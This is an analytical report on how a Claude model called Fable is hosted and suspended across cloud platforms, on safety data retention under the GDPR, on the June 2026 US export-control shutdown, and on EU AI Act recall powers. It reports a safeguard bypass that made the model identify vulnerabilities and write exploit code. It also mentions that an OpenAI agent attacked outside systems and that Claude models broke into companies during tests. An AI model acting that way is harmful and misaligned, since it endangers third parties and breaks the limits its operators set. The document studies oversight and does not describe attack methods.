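Amazon's cloud company, Amazon Web Services (AWS), offers models from many developers through Amazon Bedrock. Google's equivalent is Vertex AI, which Anthropic's newer pages appear to list as Google Cloud's Agent Platform. Under Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms*, AWS hosts and manages Bedrock, and Google hosts and manages Vertex AI. Each host operates the copy of Fable that answers its customers.

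Claude Platform on AWS is different because Anthropic runs it. AWS checks the customer's login and handles billing, according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform on AWS*, and Anthropic processes the prompts. Anthropic uses AWS machines for workspaces (separate project areas) created since 18 September 2026, and may use machines elsewhere for older ones.

Microsoft sells Claude through Foundry, the model catalogue on its Azure cloud, but says Anthropic "operates the inference and is the data processor". Some Claude models can run on Azure machines, but even for these, Microsoft's documentation calls Anthropic the seller and operator, as Tech Wire Asia (2026) reported. Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry* lists every Fable version as available only on Anthropic's own infrastructure, so an insurer that picks Fable from Microsoft's catalogue and pays for it on its Azure bill is sending its claims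 data to Anthropic.

Some customers object to this even for the models that run on Azure. In July, InfoQ (2026) noted that Foundry had no European data zone for Claude and that Anthropic's staff could review flagged content. It quoted a Reddit user who said that a client, a big Dutch bank, did not allow Claude through Foundry for this reason.

The table covers Fable as of early December 2026. The entries on cutting off a customer are partly inferred from who controls the logins and the machines.

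| Route to Fable | Who runs the copy | Who can cut off a customer | Who holds prompts kept for safety checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Bedrock | AWS | AWS directly; Anthropic by contract, through AWS | AWS |
| Google Vertex AI | Google | Google directly; Anthropic by contract, through Google | They stay in Google's cloud |
| Claude Platform on AWS | Anthropic | Anthropic directly; AWS by refusing the login | Anthropic |
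| Microsoft Foundry | Anthropic | Anthropic directly; Microsoft by closing the Azure account | Anthropic |

### Who can cut a customer off

The insurer buys Fable on Bedrock from Anthropic, although AWS runs the model and sends the invoice. The contract is among the licences in AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock*, in a version dated 18 August 2025. European customers contract with Anthropic's Irish company.

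Anthropic may suspend a customer if it reasonably believes that there is "a risk to or attack on any of the Services", that the customer is breaking its usage rules, or that the law forbids the service or would make it materially more expensive. It may also suspend a customer if one of its suppliers cuts it off. These grounds would cover a government order, but they are less suited to a danger that comes from the model itself. If Anthropic learned that Fable could help an ordinary user make a weapon, and no customer had yet broken a rule, it would have to interpret "risk to ... any of the Services" broadly or end the contract with 30 days' notice.

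Anthropic excludes all liability for the consequences of a suspension. An insurer whose claims pile up for a week would therefore normally recover nothing from Anthropic, even if a false alarm caused the suspension. This removes much of the developer's cost of stopping a model by mistake, at least where the law allows such a broad exclusion.

AWS uses software to look for use that breaks its own rules or the developer's. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS may then email the customer to ask for an explanation, and it may suspend the customer's access to one model or to all of Bedrock if the customer has broken the rules or does not answer.

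Anthropic has a contractual right to suspend a Bedrock customer, but it depends on AWS to carry out the suspension. When Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June, it asked AWS to revoke access for all users, according to InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic would not have needed to ask the cloud provider to do this on Foundry or Claude Platform on AWS.

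Developers depend more on AWS when customers have customised their models. Bedrock lets customers fine-tune some models by training them further on their own data. Under AWS's service terms of May 2026, the customer has exclusive use of the fine-tuned model and the original developer cannot access it. A developer that discovered a dangerous flaw in the original model would need AWS to find and stop the customised copies.

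### OpenAI's models on the same clouds

Microsoft's contractual role is different for OpenAI's models. Microsoft runs them on Azure itself, and it describes itself as the data processor for models it hosts. According to an answer on the Microsoft Learn forum, any zero data retention that customers have for OpenAI's models on Azure does not extend to Claude.

An insurer could use both models through one Foundry account and one bill, but its prompts would go to Microsoft as processor for one model and to Anthropic for the other. A regulator that wanted to stop both would need to address a different company for each, which would not be obvious from the insurer's invoice.

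On Bedrock, AWS holds the retained data for both Fable and OpenAI's models, for up to 30 days. For Fable it keeps all traffic, and its staff may read what its software flags. For most OpenAI models it keeps only flagged traffic, for automated checks. It retains nothing under this policy for four OpenAI models, all of them open-weight. AWS gives no reason for the exemption, but keeping prompts on one cloud would do little to control a model that anyone can run elsewhere.

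### Thirty days of prompts

Before Fable 5, Bedrock's selling point was that model developers never saw what customers typed. AWS's May service terms allowed AWS to share information about a customer's use of a model with its developer, but not the customer's content. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* likewise assured customers, without qualification, that Anthropic's technology did not give it access to their content on Bedrock or Vertex AI. According to InfoQ, Bedrock passed companies' legal and security reviews because of this separation.

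On the day Fable 5 was released, AWS announced that customers would now have to agree to share their data with Anthropic before using the model. Anthropic required 30-day retention of prompts and outputs, as well as human review. The data would leave AWS's security boundary. The same rule would apply to future models of similar or greater capability.

Anthropic set out its reasons in *Data retention practices for Covered Models*. Some attacks can be detected only across many requests. For example, an attacker might send hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden question, hoping one will get through. A filter that checks each prompt separately and keeps no record may miss the pattern. Anthropic said that its staff could not read the retained conversations by default, that only a small group of approved reviewers could open flagged ones, and that a log they could not alter recorded each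 access.

The conditions apply to what Anthropic calls Covered Models, wherever they are sold. Anthropic designated Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June, the 5.1 versions on 31 August and the 5.2 versions on 9 November, according to its *Covered Models*.

Bedrock enforces the condition in software. Each customer chooses a retention mode for its whole account in a region or for a single project, and Bedrock refuses a request if the model doesn't accept that mode. The June version of AWS's *Data retention* lists only one accepted mode for Fable 5, "provider_data_share". A customer with zero data retention could still use Opus 4.8 but got an error if it tried Fable 5.

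Customers can also use the retention setting to block Fable themselves, without asking AWS or Anthropic. For example, a bank's security team can forbid every retention mode except "none" across the organisation, which makes Fable unavailable to all its staff.

Customers disliked both the rule and how it was introduced. Chris Farris, a researcher at the security firm Securosis, argued that Bedrock without its neutrality was just Anthropic's own service with fewer features. He also complained that AWS had publicised the model but barely mentioned the control that let companies block data sharing. A German user on Reddit called the rule a deal breaker. Healthcare companies asked whether they now needed a separate contract with Anthropic before sending it patients' data. These are a few vocal critics, but Anthropic later conceded that many customers, especially in regulated industries, had found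 it difficult to use models with data retention.

### From Anthropic's reviewers to Amazon's

AWS then took over the storage and the review, though the exact date is unclear from the documents. Over the summer, an answer on the AWS re:Post forum still showed data sharing as the only mode Fable 5 accepted. By 26 July Anthropic was telling Bedrock customers that the retained data stayed in AWS. But AWS did not remove the clause about transfers to Anthropic from its service terms until some time between 21 August and 2 September, according to *Change record* (2026) by ConductAtlas, an automated tracker of companies' terms. The tracker's advice to customers is still based on their content going to Anthropic, so it is better evidence for when the clause was removed than for what the removal changed.

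When Fable 5.1 came out on 1 September, AWS said that Amazon personnel did the review and that the model did not require sharing data with its developer. The new mode is called "aws_review". According to the current version of AWS's *Data retention*, no content goes to developers, even from customers who still have the June setting. One of AWS's two pages limits possible human review to flagged traffic, while the other allows it for any request.

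Anthropic's terms allow it more access to customer data than current practice involves. The Covered Models clause lets Anthropic retain and review inputs and outputs, overriding any earlier promise of zero data retention. When the data come through a cloud platform, Anthropic agrees to process them "on Customer's behalf" under its data processing agreement, and the customer must confirm this to the cloud company. AWS has stopped passing the data on, but the customer has still agreed that Anthropic may have them, so much of the paperwork would already be in place if AWS resumed sharing.

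That clause also bears on whether Anthropic is AWS's sub-processor or the insurer's own processor. InfoQ described it as a sub-processor, which would make AWS fully liable to the insurer for what Anthropic did with the claims. Anthropic's wording makes it the insurer's own processor, under a separate contract. In that case the insurer would have to pursue Anthropic directly, and AWS would only have forwarded the data on instruction.

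### Letting customers keep the records

Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), which Anthropic announced on 1 September, is meant to move the records again, this time to the customer. Under the design in Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, an insurer could store its prompts and outputs in its own cloud account, encrypted with its own keys. Anthropic's automated systems would analyse a rolling window of this traffic for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to build cyber or biological weapons, or stolen login details. Warnings would go to the insurer's staff, and no Anthropic employee would need to read anything.

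Anthropic developed the plan with more than 100 customers. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* reports that these included eight members of a risk centre for large American financial institutions, whose president, Scott DePasquale, said they had defined who holds the data, who holds the keys and "under what conditions a human is ever permitted to look". The Stack noted that OpenAI had introduced a similar policy the month before.

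Anthropic planned to introduce EFS in phases from the autumn. Meanwhile, eligible customers can use Fable with zero data retention, although on Bedrock this option ends on 31 December 2026. The checks across many requests, which were the reason for the June rule, therefore do not run for these customers. Filters that examine each request still apply, and Anthropic can withdraw the concession if somebody misuses it.

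Customers also have some say in whether they qualify, but they don't make the final decision. In October, AWS's *Data retention* still directed customers who wanted zero data retention for Claude to Anthropic, which managed eligibility. Customers now ask AWS, but they must still be eligible for Anthropic's programme.

EFS solves the banks' confidentiality problem better than the problem of who acts on a warning. If a criminal has stolen an employee's password, the bank has every reason to respond quickly and knows its own systems best. If the customer's management is misusing the model, or a small firm bought access in order to misuse it, the warning goes to the people responsible. Anthropic says that its enforcement systems continue to apply to customers with zero data retention, so it still has the power to cut them off. But its announcement of EFS sets no deadline for a customer to act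 on a warning, and Capita took 58 hours to act on one despite a target of one hour.

### Is Anthropic still a processor?

Each party's role depends on the operation. If the insurer asks Fable to sort a claim from a woman with a back injury, the roles for the sorting itself are ordinary. The insurer decides why the claim goes to the model, and whoever runs the model does so on the insurer's behalf.

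Keeping the claim for 30 days is a separate operation, and for it Anthropic made nearly every decision that the European Data Protection Board reserves for the controller. Anthropic chose to keep all traffic and required retention even for customers who had negotiated no retention. It also set the retention period. It requires at least 30 days and AWS promises customers no more than 30, so AWS has no choice. The insurer decided only whether to use the model.

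Anthropic can reasonably answer that retention is a security feature of the product and that, by choosing Fable, the insurer instructed Anthropic to apply it. The Board accepts that a customer can remain the controller even if the supplier offers standard terms and will not change them, and the insurer could have stayed with Opus 4.8. Processors also have their own duty to keep data secure, and searching for stolen passwords protects the insurer's claimants as well as the public.

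The argument works for stolen passwords, but not for most of the rest. Searching everyone's prompts for signs of espionage or weapons work protects outsiders, and Anthropic would want to do it even if every customer objected, so it looks like Anthropic's own purpose. The EDPS treated Microsoft as a controller on the same ground. Safety is a more admirable purpose than Microsoft's internal reporting, but the test does not depend on whether the purpose is good. Anthropic is therefore probably a controller for the safety retention, and a processor for sorting claims on the routes where it runs the model.

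If so, Anthropic needs its own legal basis for keeping the woman's claim. Its legitimate interest in preventing misuse might suffice for her name and address, but not for details of her injury, because health data need a further exception that ordinary business interests do not provide. The insurer would also need a right to pass her data on for this purpose, because the Danish school cases showed that a customer cannot authorise a use it has no right to allow.

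### Is AWS, when it reviews for Anthropic?

Since the move to AWS, Anthropic no longer holds the data, but its requirement still applies, and AWS reviews content only for models whose developer requires it. That may be enough to keep Anthropic a controller under the Court of Justice's rulings. The court found the academy in Schleswig-Holstein to be a joint controller although it never saw its visitors' data, and IAB Europe to be one because it wrote rules that others followed. Both had an interest in the result. Anthropic's position resembles IAB Europe's, though less so if AWS never tells Anthropic what its reviewers find.

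AWS says that a customer who selects the new mode is "explicitly instructing us to retain your inputs and outputs" so that AWS can carry out the review the developer requires. This careful wording turns a condition of sale into the customer instruction that a processor needs. The instruction is clearer than the Commission's original contract with Microsoft because it specifies the data, the period and the reviewer, and because the customer has to take a deliberate step. But it resembles that contract in that the supplier wrote it and the customer could only accept it or do without the model.

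AWS is probably a processor while it only stores the prompts and checks them as the mode provides. It could be acting for the insurer, for Anthropic, or for both as joint controllers, and the third reading seems to fit the facts best. If AWS uses what its reviewers find to enforce its own rules and close accounts, it would be deciding for itself what the data are for, and would be a controller of that use. AWS's role could therefore change while one employee reads a single prompt.

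### Joint control and the suppliers' objection

Sharing control would fit the ICO's emerging view that joint control is the more likely result with closed models. But Anthropic, AWS and Microsoft all call whichever of them handles the prompts a "processor" in their documents.

The main objection to making cloud hosts joint controllers also applies to Anthropic, because Anthropic cannot judge whether the insurer should have collected the woman's medical history. Asking to see that history would further reduce her privacy. A supplier with a million customers could hardly negotiate with each one about who answers claimants' requests. Customers might not welcome the change either, because a joint controller has a say in the processing that a processor, at least on paper, does not.

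The objection is much weaker if control is divided by operation, as the Court of Justice did in *Fashion ID*, than if the whole service is treated as jointly controlled. The insurer alone would be responsible for collecting the claim and deciding what to do with it, and Anthropic would share responsibility only for the 30 days of retention it insisted on. EFS would reduce Anthropic's share further, because the insurer would hold the records and read the warnings. Anthropic would still have some control, because it would require the monitoring and decide what counts as a sign of misuse.

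## The June 2026 suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic shut off Fable 5 for everyone, on every cloud, because of an export-control order from the US Department of Commerce. Customers had been using the model for little more than three days. Nolan (2026) reported in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* that the US government had never before used export controls to halt a commercial AI model already in wide public use.

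### A warning from a host

Officials were already uneasy about Anthropic's strongest models. In April, under a programme called Project Glasswing, the company had given a small group of American technology and financial firms an earlier Mythos model to find and repair flaws in their own software. The government later approved 111 more organisations, many of them abroad. Anthropic then added about 50 others, including a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of links to China. According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable came out.

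Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. A source close to the company told the news site Axios that Anthropic had told the government about the release several times and nobody had objected.

Amazon's researchers then tested Fable and found a way around its safeguards. With certain prompts, the model identified software vulnerabilities, and in one case it wrote code showing how to exploit one. Amazon told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials on a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did the same day. He added that the hacking abilities of all developers' leading models worried him.

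This version comes from people close to Amazon. Nolan cites a Politico report that the government had asked Amazon for its view of the model, so the call may have been less accidental than it sounds. At least five other companies also contacted senior officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*. Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, which gave it a strong financial reason to keep the matter private.

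### Four hours and five minutes

The table gives the events from Friday 12 June in Eastern time. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) is the source for the letter's arrival. The AWS notice and the last entry are from copies by the outage tracker Pingoru, in *Amazon Bedrock — N. Virginia* (2026) and *AI Gateway* (2026) respectively.

| Time | Event | Time since the letter |
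|---|---|---|
| Friday, early | Officials spend hours asking Anthropic to withdraw the model | |
| 1:00 pm | Officials give Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down | |
| 2:30 pm | The 90 minutes run out | |
| 5:21 pm | Anthropic receives the Commerce Department's letter | 0 |
| 9:26 pm (01:26 UTC) | AWS announces that Anthropic has asked it to revoke access for all users in all regions | 4 h 5 min |
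| About 10 pm | Users have lost access to Fable | About 4 h 40 min |
| Saturday, 4:25 am | Netlify, a web platform that passes requests on to the model, reports that they are failing | 11 h 4 min |

The two sides disagree about what happened that morning. An official told Axios that hours of talks had failed, while an Anthropic source said the company first heard of a national security threat on the 1 pm call.

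The four hours and five minutes run from the order to a host's public notice, so they do not measure how long AWS needed to act. Neither company has said when Anthropic's request reached AWS or when access on Bedrock ended, and turning off access may have taken minutes. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was still arguing with officials after they told the company that the controls were coming. Four hours would have been barely quick enough in Capita's case and would have left no margin if someone had been using Fable for an attack that evening.

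In his letter to Anthropic, quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required a licence before either model went to any destination abroad or to any "foreign person" anywhere, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. American export rules treat giving a foreign national access inside the United States as an export, so the order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. As CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out, Lutnick did not order a general shutdown. Anthropic chose one because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

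OpenAI had an easier task in 2023, when it needed only to block users in Italy. A service can usually guess which country a user is connecting from, but not the user's nationality. The hosts could hardly have helped, since AWS knows which company pays for an account but seldom knows the nationality of the employee using it. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advises developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls based on users' nationality.

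### Google, Microsoft and the resellers

Google ran its own copy of Fable, so it presumably had to switch the model off, as AWS did, but it left almost no public record of doing so. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* list the launch on 9 June but not the withdrawal or the return. When Anthropic's Sonnet 5 came out at the end of June, a post on Google Cloud's forum said Fable would "also be returning soon", which confirms that the model had been withdrawn but not when.

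Microsoft, which does not itself run Fable on Foundry, did not add a note about the suspension to its launch announcement. Its subsidiary GitHub had offered Fable in its coding assistant, Copilot, since the model's release. On 12 June, GitHub (2026) announced that it had suspended the model across all Copilot products, "following Anthropic's announcement", and apologised to customers.

Companies further down the supply chain had less warning. At GitLab, a platform for software developers, users who selected Fable got error messages, and the failures raised error rates in its chat service, according to GitLab's *Duo* (2026), an incident record dated 13 June. The model seems to have become unavailable before GitLab had removed it from the options shown to users. Vercel, which sells access to many developers' models through one interface, suspended Fable for all users and wrote that it did not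 know "if or when" access would return (Vercel's *Claude Fable 5 access suspended on AI Gateway*).

Customers abroad had no say in the suspension. The British MP Al Carns said UK hospitals, companies and researchers were using Fable when it was suspended. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, compared AI to electricity and said that others can cut off infrastructure they control. Data protection law requires a processor to tell its customer before changing suppliers, but no one had a comparable duty to warn customers that they would lose the model that night.

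### Was the order justified?

Lutnick's letter cited a fear that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models, according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald. Anthropic complained that the letter contained no specific details. When officials spoke to journalists, they emphasized Anthropic's conduct instead. David Sacks, a White House adviser, said the administration had asked Amodei to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and had reluctantly imposed the controls after he refused. Lawrence (2026) reported in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness". A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that a quick fix or pause would have avoided the whole affair.

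Nolan also cites a Semafor report that officials suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the weakness. The evidence for this is unclear, and Anthropic said the White House had never raised it.

The letter concerned who might use the models, while the spoken complaint was about how Anthropic had reacted to a warning. That complaint resembles the ICO's criticism of Capita, but Capita had an internal target and a statutory duty to respond. Officials could not point to any rule on how quickly Anthropic had to deal with a report like Amazon's.

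In its 12 June statement, Anthropic replied that the weakness was narrow. It said that the vulnerabilities it had seen were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without a bypass. It added that no developer can make a model completely resistant to such bypasses, so applying the same standard to all developers would stop almost all new releases. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

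Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that, in the company's later tests, several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities and every model tested could reproduce the one exploit demonstration. Anthropic was testing a charge against its own product, but Katie Moussouris, who runs the firm Luta Security, reached a similar view after Anthropic showed her Amazon's report. She told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions that defenders of computer systems need to ask. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* reports that more than a hundred executives from companies including Adobe, Zoom and Google asked the government to lift the ban.

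Lawyers and policy experts criticised the method. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Fortune that the letter relied on powers never designed for publicly accessible AI systems, especially those whose users send requests to a model without receiving a copy. He called its legal ground "very shaky". Dean Ball, who had briefly served in the Trump administration, called the move "simply cartoonish". Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that it could make developers less open with the government. Cloud hosts could also become less open, because they may hesitate to report a weakness if doing so might end their customers' access to a popular model.

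The published evidence on the technical dispute favours Anthropic, partly because the government has published none of its own. The government's complaint about Anthropic's response is harder to dismiss. A credible company had warned officials, Anthropic considered the warning exaggerated, and officials had no procedure for finding out within a day who was right.

### How the models came back

Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost daily, but by 16 June the talks had stalled. On 26 June Lutnick allowed "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 again but did not mention Fable, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. The model with fewer safeguards therefore returned first. Its users were a small group of American organisations known to Anthropic, whereas anybody could sign up for Fable.

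The government lifted the controls on 30 June. Anthropic restored Fable on its own services on 1 July, just over 18 days after the shutdown, and said that AWS, Google Cloud and Foundry would follow "as quickly as possible". GitHub restored it in Copilot the same day, according to a GitHub post on X that the site traeai copied. Vercel also restored it that day. Zheng (2026) told Vercel's customers in *Claude Fable 5 access restored on AI Gateway* that the model was unchanged and only the filters around it were new.

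Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the technique in Amazon's report in more than 99% of cases. The filter also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming, so Vercel advised its customers to set up a second model as a fallback.

Anthropic committed to giving the government early access to models that advance abilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, before release. It will quickly tell officials about serious bypasses and share the fixes for testing. It will also supply staff and computing power for joint research, and work with other developers towards a voluntary common standard.

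Anthropic also began working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google to draft a scale for the severity of such bypasses. It would rate each bypass on four things: how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's discovery would score low on the first, since weaker models could do the same. Officials might have scored it differently, and the scale would help only if someone both sides trusted did the scoring.

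Anthropic promises to start introducing countermeasures to the most severe bypasses as soon as it has confirmed their severity. The commitments include no deadline for withdrawing a model and no requirements for hosts.

### The host's two parts

The order bound only Anthropic, which had to get other companies to act, much as the European Commission needed Microsoft's help to comply with the EDPS. Anthropic was better placed than the Commission because it owned the models and its contracts let it require the clouds to cut customers off. One letter to Anthropic therefore stopped copies that its staff did not operate. An order to a single customer could not have done that, and an order to AWS alone would have left Google's copy running.

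When AWS revoked access, it acted like a processor under data protection law, following Anthropic's request and saying so publicly. Amazon's earlier warning to officials does not fit that role, because a processor must report a breach to its controller, not to the regulator. Had Amazon told only Anthropic, officials would have learned of the weakness only if Anthropic had thought it worth reporting, and Anthropic thought it was minor. Whether or not Amazon was right about the danger, if a host may report only to the developer, the company with the most to lose from a suspension decides whether officials are told.

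Amazon also appears to have kept selling Fable on Bedrock for more than a day after Jassy's call to Bessent. AWS could have removed the model from its own catalogue on Thursday. Perhaps Amazon did not consider the weakness serious enough to do so, or preferred to leave the decision to Anthropic and the government. No law specified which of them should act, or by when.

### Nobody refused

Anthropic disagreed with the order but complied the same evening. AWS did what Anthropic asked, and no host is known to have resisted. Everyone involved in the decision was American, had staff and property within the US government's reach, and wanted to keep doing business in the country. DeepSeek's reply to the Italian regulator shows that a developer with less at stake can respond very differently.

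If Anthropic had refused, officials could have pursued it for penalties while AWS and Google kept answering customers' requests. The quoted licence requirement was addressed to Anthropic, and officials may have needed a further order to enforce it against the hosts. AWS would have had to decide whether to withdraw the model without a request if Anthropic's systems had been down, or whether a request was genuine if an intruder had controlled Anthropic's accounts. Revoking access presumably left the weights on the hosts' machines, which would have made it easier to restore the service in July, but it would not have stopped anyone who had already stolen a copy from using it.

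## The EU AI Act and the DORA rules for banks' cloud suppliers

The American order of June 2026 relied on export rules that were not written for AI services. Two European Union laws fit the subject better. The AI Act of 2024 assigns companies roles based on what they do with an AI model or product, and lets the European Commission demand that a developer take a model off the market. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) covers the technology that banks and insurers buy from outside suppliers, and lets EU authorities supervise the largest cloud companies directly.

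### Who counts as the provider of a model

The AI Act distinguishes a model from an AI system, the finished product that people use. Fable is a model, and a claims assistant built on it is a system. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 25* defines the provider of a general-purpose model as whoever develops it, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name or trademark. Anthropic is therefore the provider of Fable on every cloud. The Act also covers providers outside the EU (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026), so DeepSeek's reply to the Italian regulator would not work here either.

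A company that builds somebody else's model into its own system is a downstream provider, and a company that uses a system in its work is a deployer. An insurer that buys a finished claims assistant is only a deployer. If it builds the assistant itself on Fable, it is also the assistant's provider, but Anthropic remains the provider of the model.

The AI Act assigns these roles according to who makes and sells something, whereas the GDPR assigns its roles according to who makes the key decisions. The AI Act's test is cruder, but it usually makes clear in advance who holds each role. On 12 June, nobody would have needed an investigation like the EDPS's to identify Fable's provider.

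### When a modification creates a new provider

The Commission explained how it interprets these definitions in guidelines of 18 July 2025, which it announced in *Learn more about the guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* (European Commission, 2025). The guidelines do not bind the courts, but the Commission's AI Office bases its enforcement on them.

A company that changes a model significantly becomes the provider of a new one. The Commission generally presumes a change is significant if it uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). If a developer trained a model with 3 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, an insurer that fine-tuned it on old claims would generally be presumed to be the provider of a new model only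 if it used more than 10²⁵ operations. The Act uses the same threshold to presume that a model trained from scratch is among the most dangerous.

Developers often keep their training figures secret. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* (2025) notes that other thresholds then apply, depending on how risky the original model is. For the riskiest class, the guidelines set the threshold at a third of 10²⁵ operations, far more than an ordinary customer would use for fine-tuning.

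The customised copies on Amazon Bedrock will therefore almost never have their own provider. Under the Act, Anthropic presumably remains the provider of the underlying model, although it depends on AWS to reach the copies.

### Articles 53 and 55

Article 53 requires every provider of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation for the authorities, give companies that build on the model the information they need, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training data. Developers of free and open-source models are exempt from some of these duties unless the model poses systemic risk (CADE Project, *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*, 2025).

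Systemic risk is the Act's term for large-scale harm that a very capable model could cause, such as help with biological weapons or a loss of human control. Article 55 adds four duties for providers of such models:

- They must evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave.
- They must assess and reduce systemic risks.
- They must track serious incidents and report them, with possible corrective measures, to the AI Office without undue delay.
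- They must protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack.

The last duty covers buildings that the developer may not own. Anthropic has to protect the machines on which AWS runs Fable, and it can do so only through its contract with AWS. If an intruder stole Fable's weights from a host, the Commission could bring a case under Article 55 against Anthropic but not against the host. Unlike Article 55, the GDPR's security duty also binds processors, which is how the ICO could fine Advanced, a processor.

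### Written agreements between suppliers

The AI Act does require one contract that resembles a data processing agreement. It applies to high-risk systems, a category that includes those used to price life and health insurance for individuals. Under Article 25(4), the provider of such a system and its suppliers must specify in writing the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply with the Act. If an insurer built a tool on Fable to price health policies, it would need such an agreement with Anthropic. It would probably also need one with AWS, since the current text in the European Commission's *Article 25* covers suppliers of "services".

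Article 25(4) requires the agreement to help the insurer understand and document the model, but it does not require the agreement to say who may suspend the model or how much notice the insurer gets. The AI Office may publish voluntary template terms for some of these contracts, and a clause on suspension and notice could easily be added there.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the digital omnibus on AI, changed these rules shortly before they were due to apply. It expressly included AI models among the supplies that need an agreement and added fines for companies that do not make one. It postponed the duty to make an agreement from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as insurance pricing, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. It left Articles 53, 55 and 93 unchanged.

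### Incidents and withdrawal in the Code of Practice

Article 55 leaves open what counts as a serious incident and how quickly a developer must act on one. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted for the Commission and completed in July 2025, fills in some of these details. Signing is voluntary, according to WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed, and Meta refused.

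The chapter on safety and security sets deadlines for a developer's initial incident report, counted from when the developer learns that its model was involved. The limit is two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of weights; 10 days for a death; and 15 days for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. The developer then sends updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident.

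The deadlines apply to reports. For withdrawal, the chapter relies on the developer's own safety framework, in which the developer sets the level of systemic risk it will accept. If a model exceeds that level, or soon will, signatories commit to measures such as restricting, withdrawing or recalling it, or adding safeguards, and to proceeding with the model only once the risk is acceptable again. The Code does not say how many hours these measures may take.

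The Code would probably not have settled the dispute over Fable, because under it the developer first judges how serious a weakness is, and Anthropic judged the one Amazon found to be minor. The AI Office could question that judgement afterwards.

The chapter also asks signatories to keep a secure internal register of the devices and locations where they store unreleased weights. A recall would need a similar list of copies. But a developer's register can only be as complete as what its hosts report to it, and that reporting is left to contracts.

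### Who can receive a recall demand

The Commission's strongest power is in Article 93. It may "request providers" to comply with Article 53, reduce a risk, or "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model" (European Commission, *Article 93*, online edition of the Act). As the Act defines these terms for AI systems, withdrawal keeps a product from reaching new customers, while a recall takes it away from existing ones. A recall of Fable would therefore have to end the insurer's access.

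Before taking that step, the Commission can demand documents under Article 91 and evaluate the model itself under Article 92. It can demand that the developer reduce a risk only if such an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern. The wording on withdrawal and recall requires only that the measure be necessary and appropriate, so the Commission could in principle act quickly. It may also open a dialogue first and make the developer's promises binding.

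A provider that refuses the Commission's request risks a fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can do nothing else directly, because the article does not mention hosts, distributors or customers. If Anthropic refused to withdraw Fable, a fine would not stop the hosts from running their copies. Washington would have had the same problem in June.

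If Anthropic did comply, a European recall would be simpler to carry out than the American order. The hosts would have to identify accounts in the EU, which they know from their contracts and billing, rather than the nationality of each user.

### Four months of enforcement

The Commission gained these powers on 2 August 2026, just as the first serious cases appeared. OpenAI had disclosed that one of its agents had attacked outside systems, and Anthropic had disclosed that Claude models had broken into three companies during cybersecurity tests. According to Foo (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic had both told the Commission before the incidents became public.

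On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, each titled "Simple request for information" (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received one (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). On 11 September Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, considers this the first time the Commission had publicly raised a recall in connection with actual incidents.

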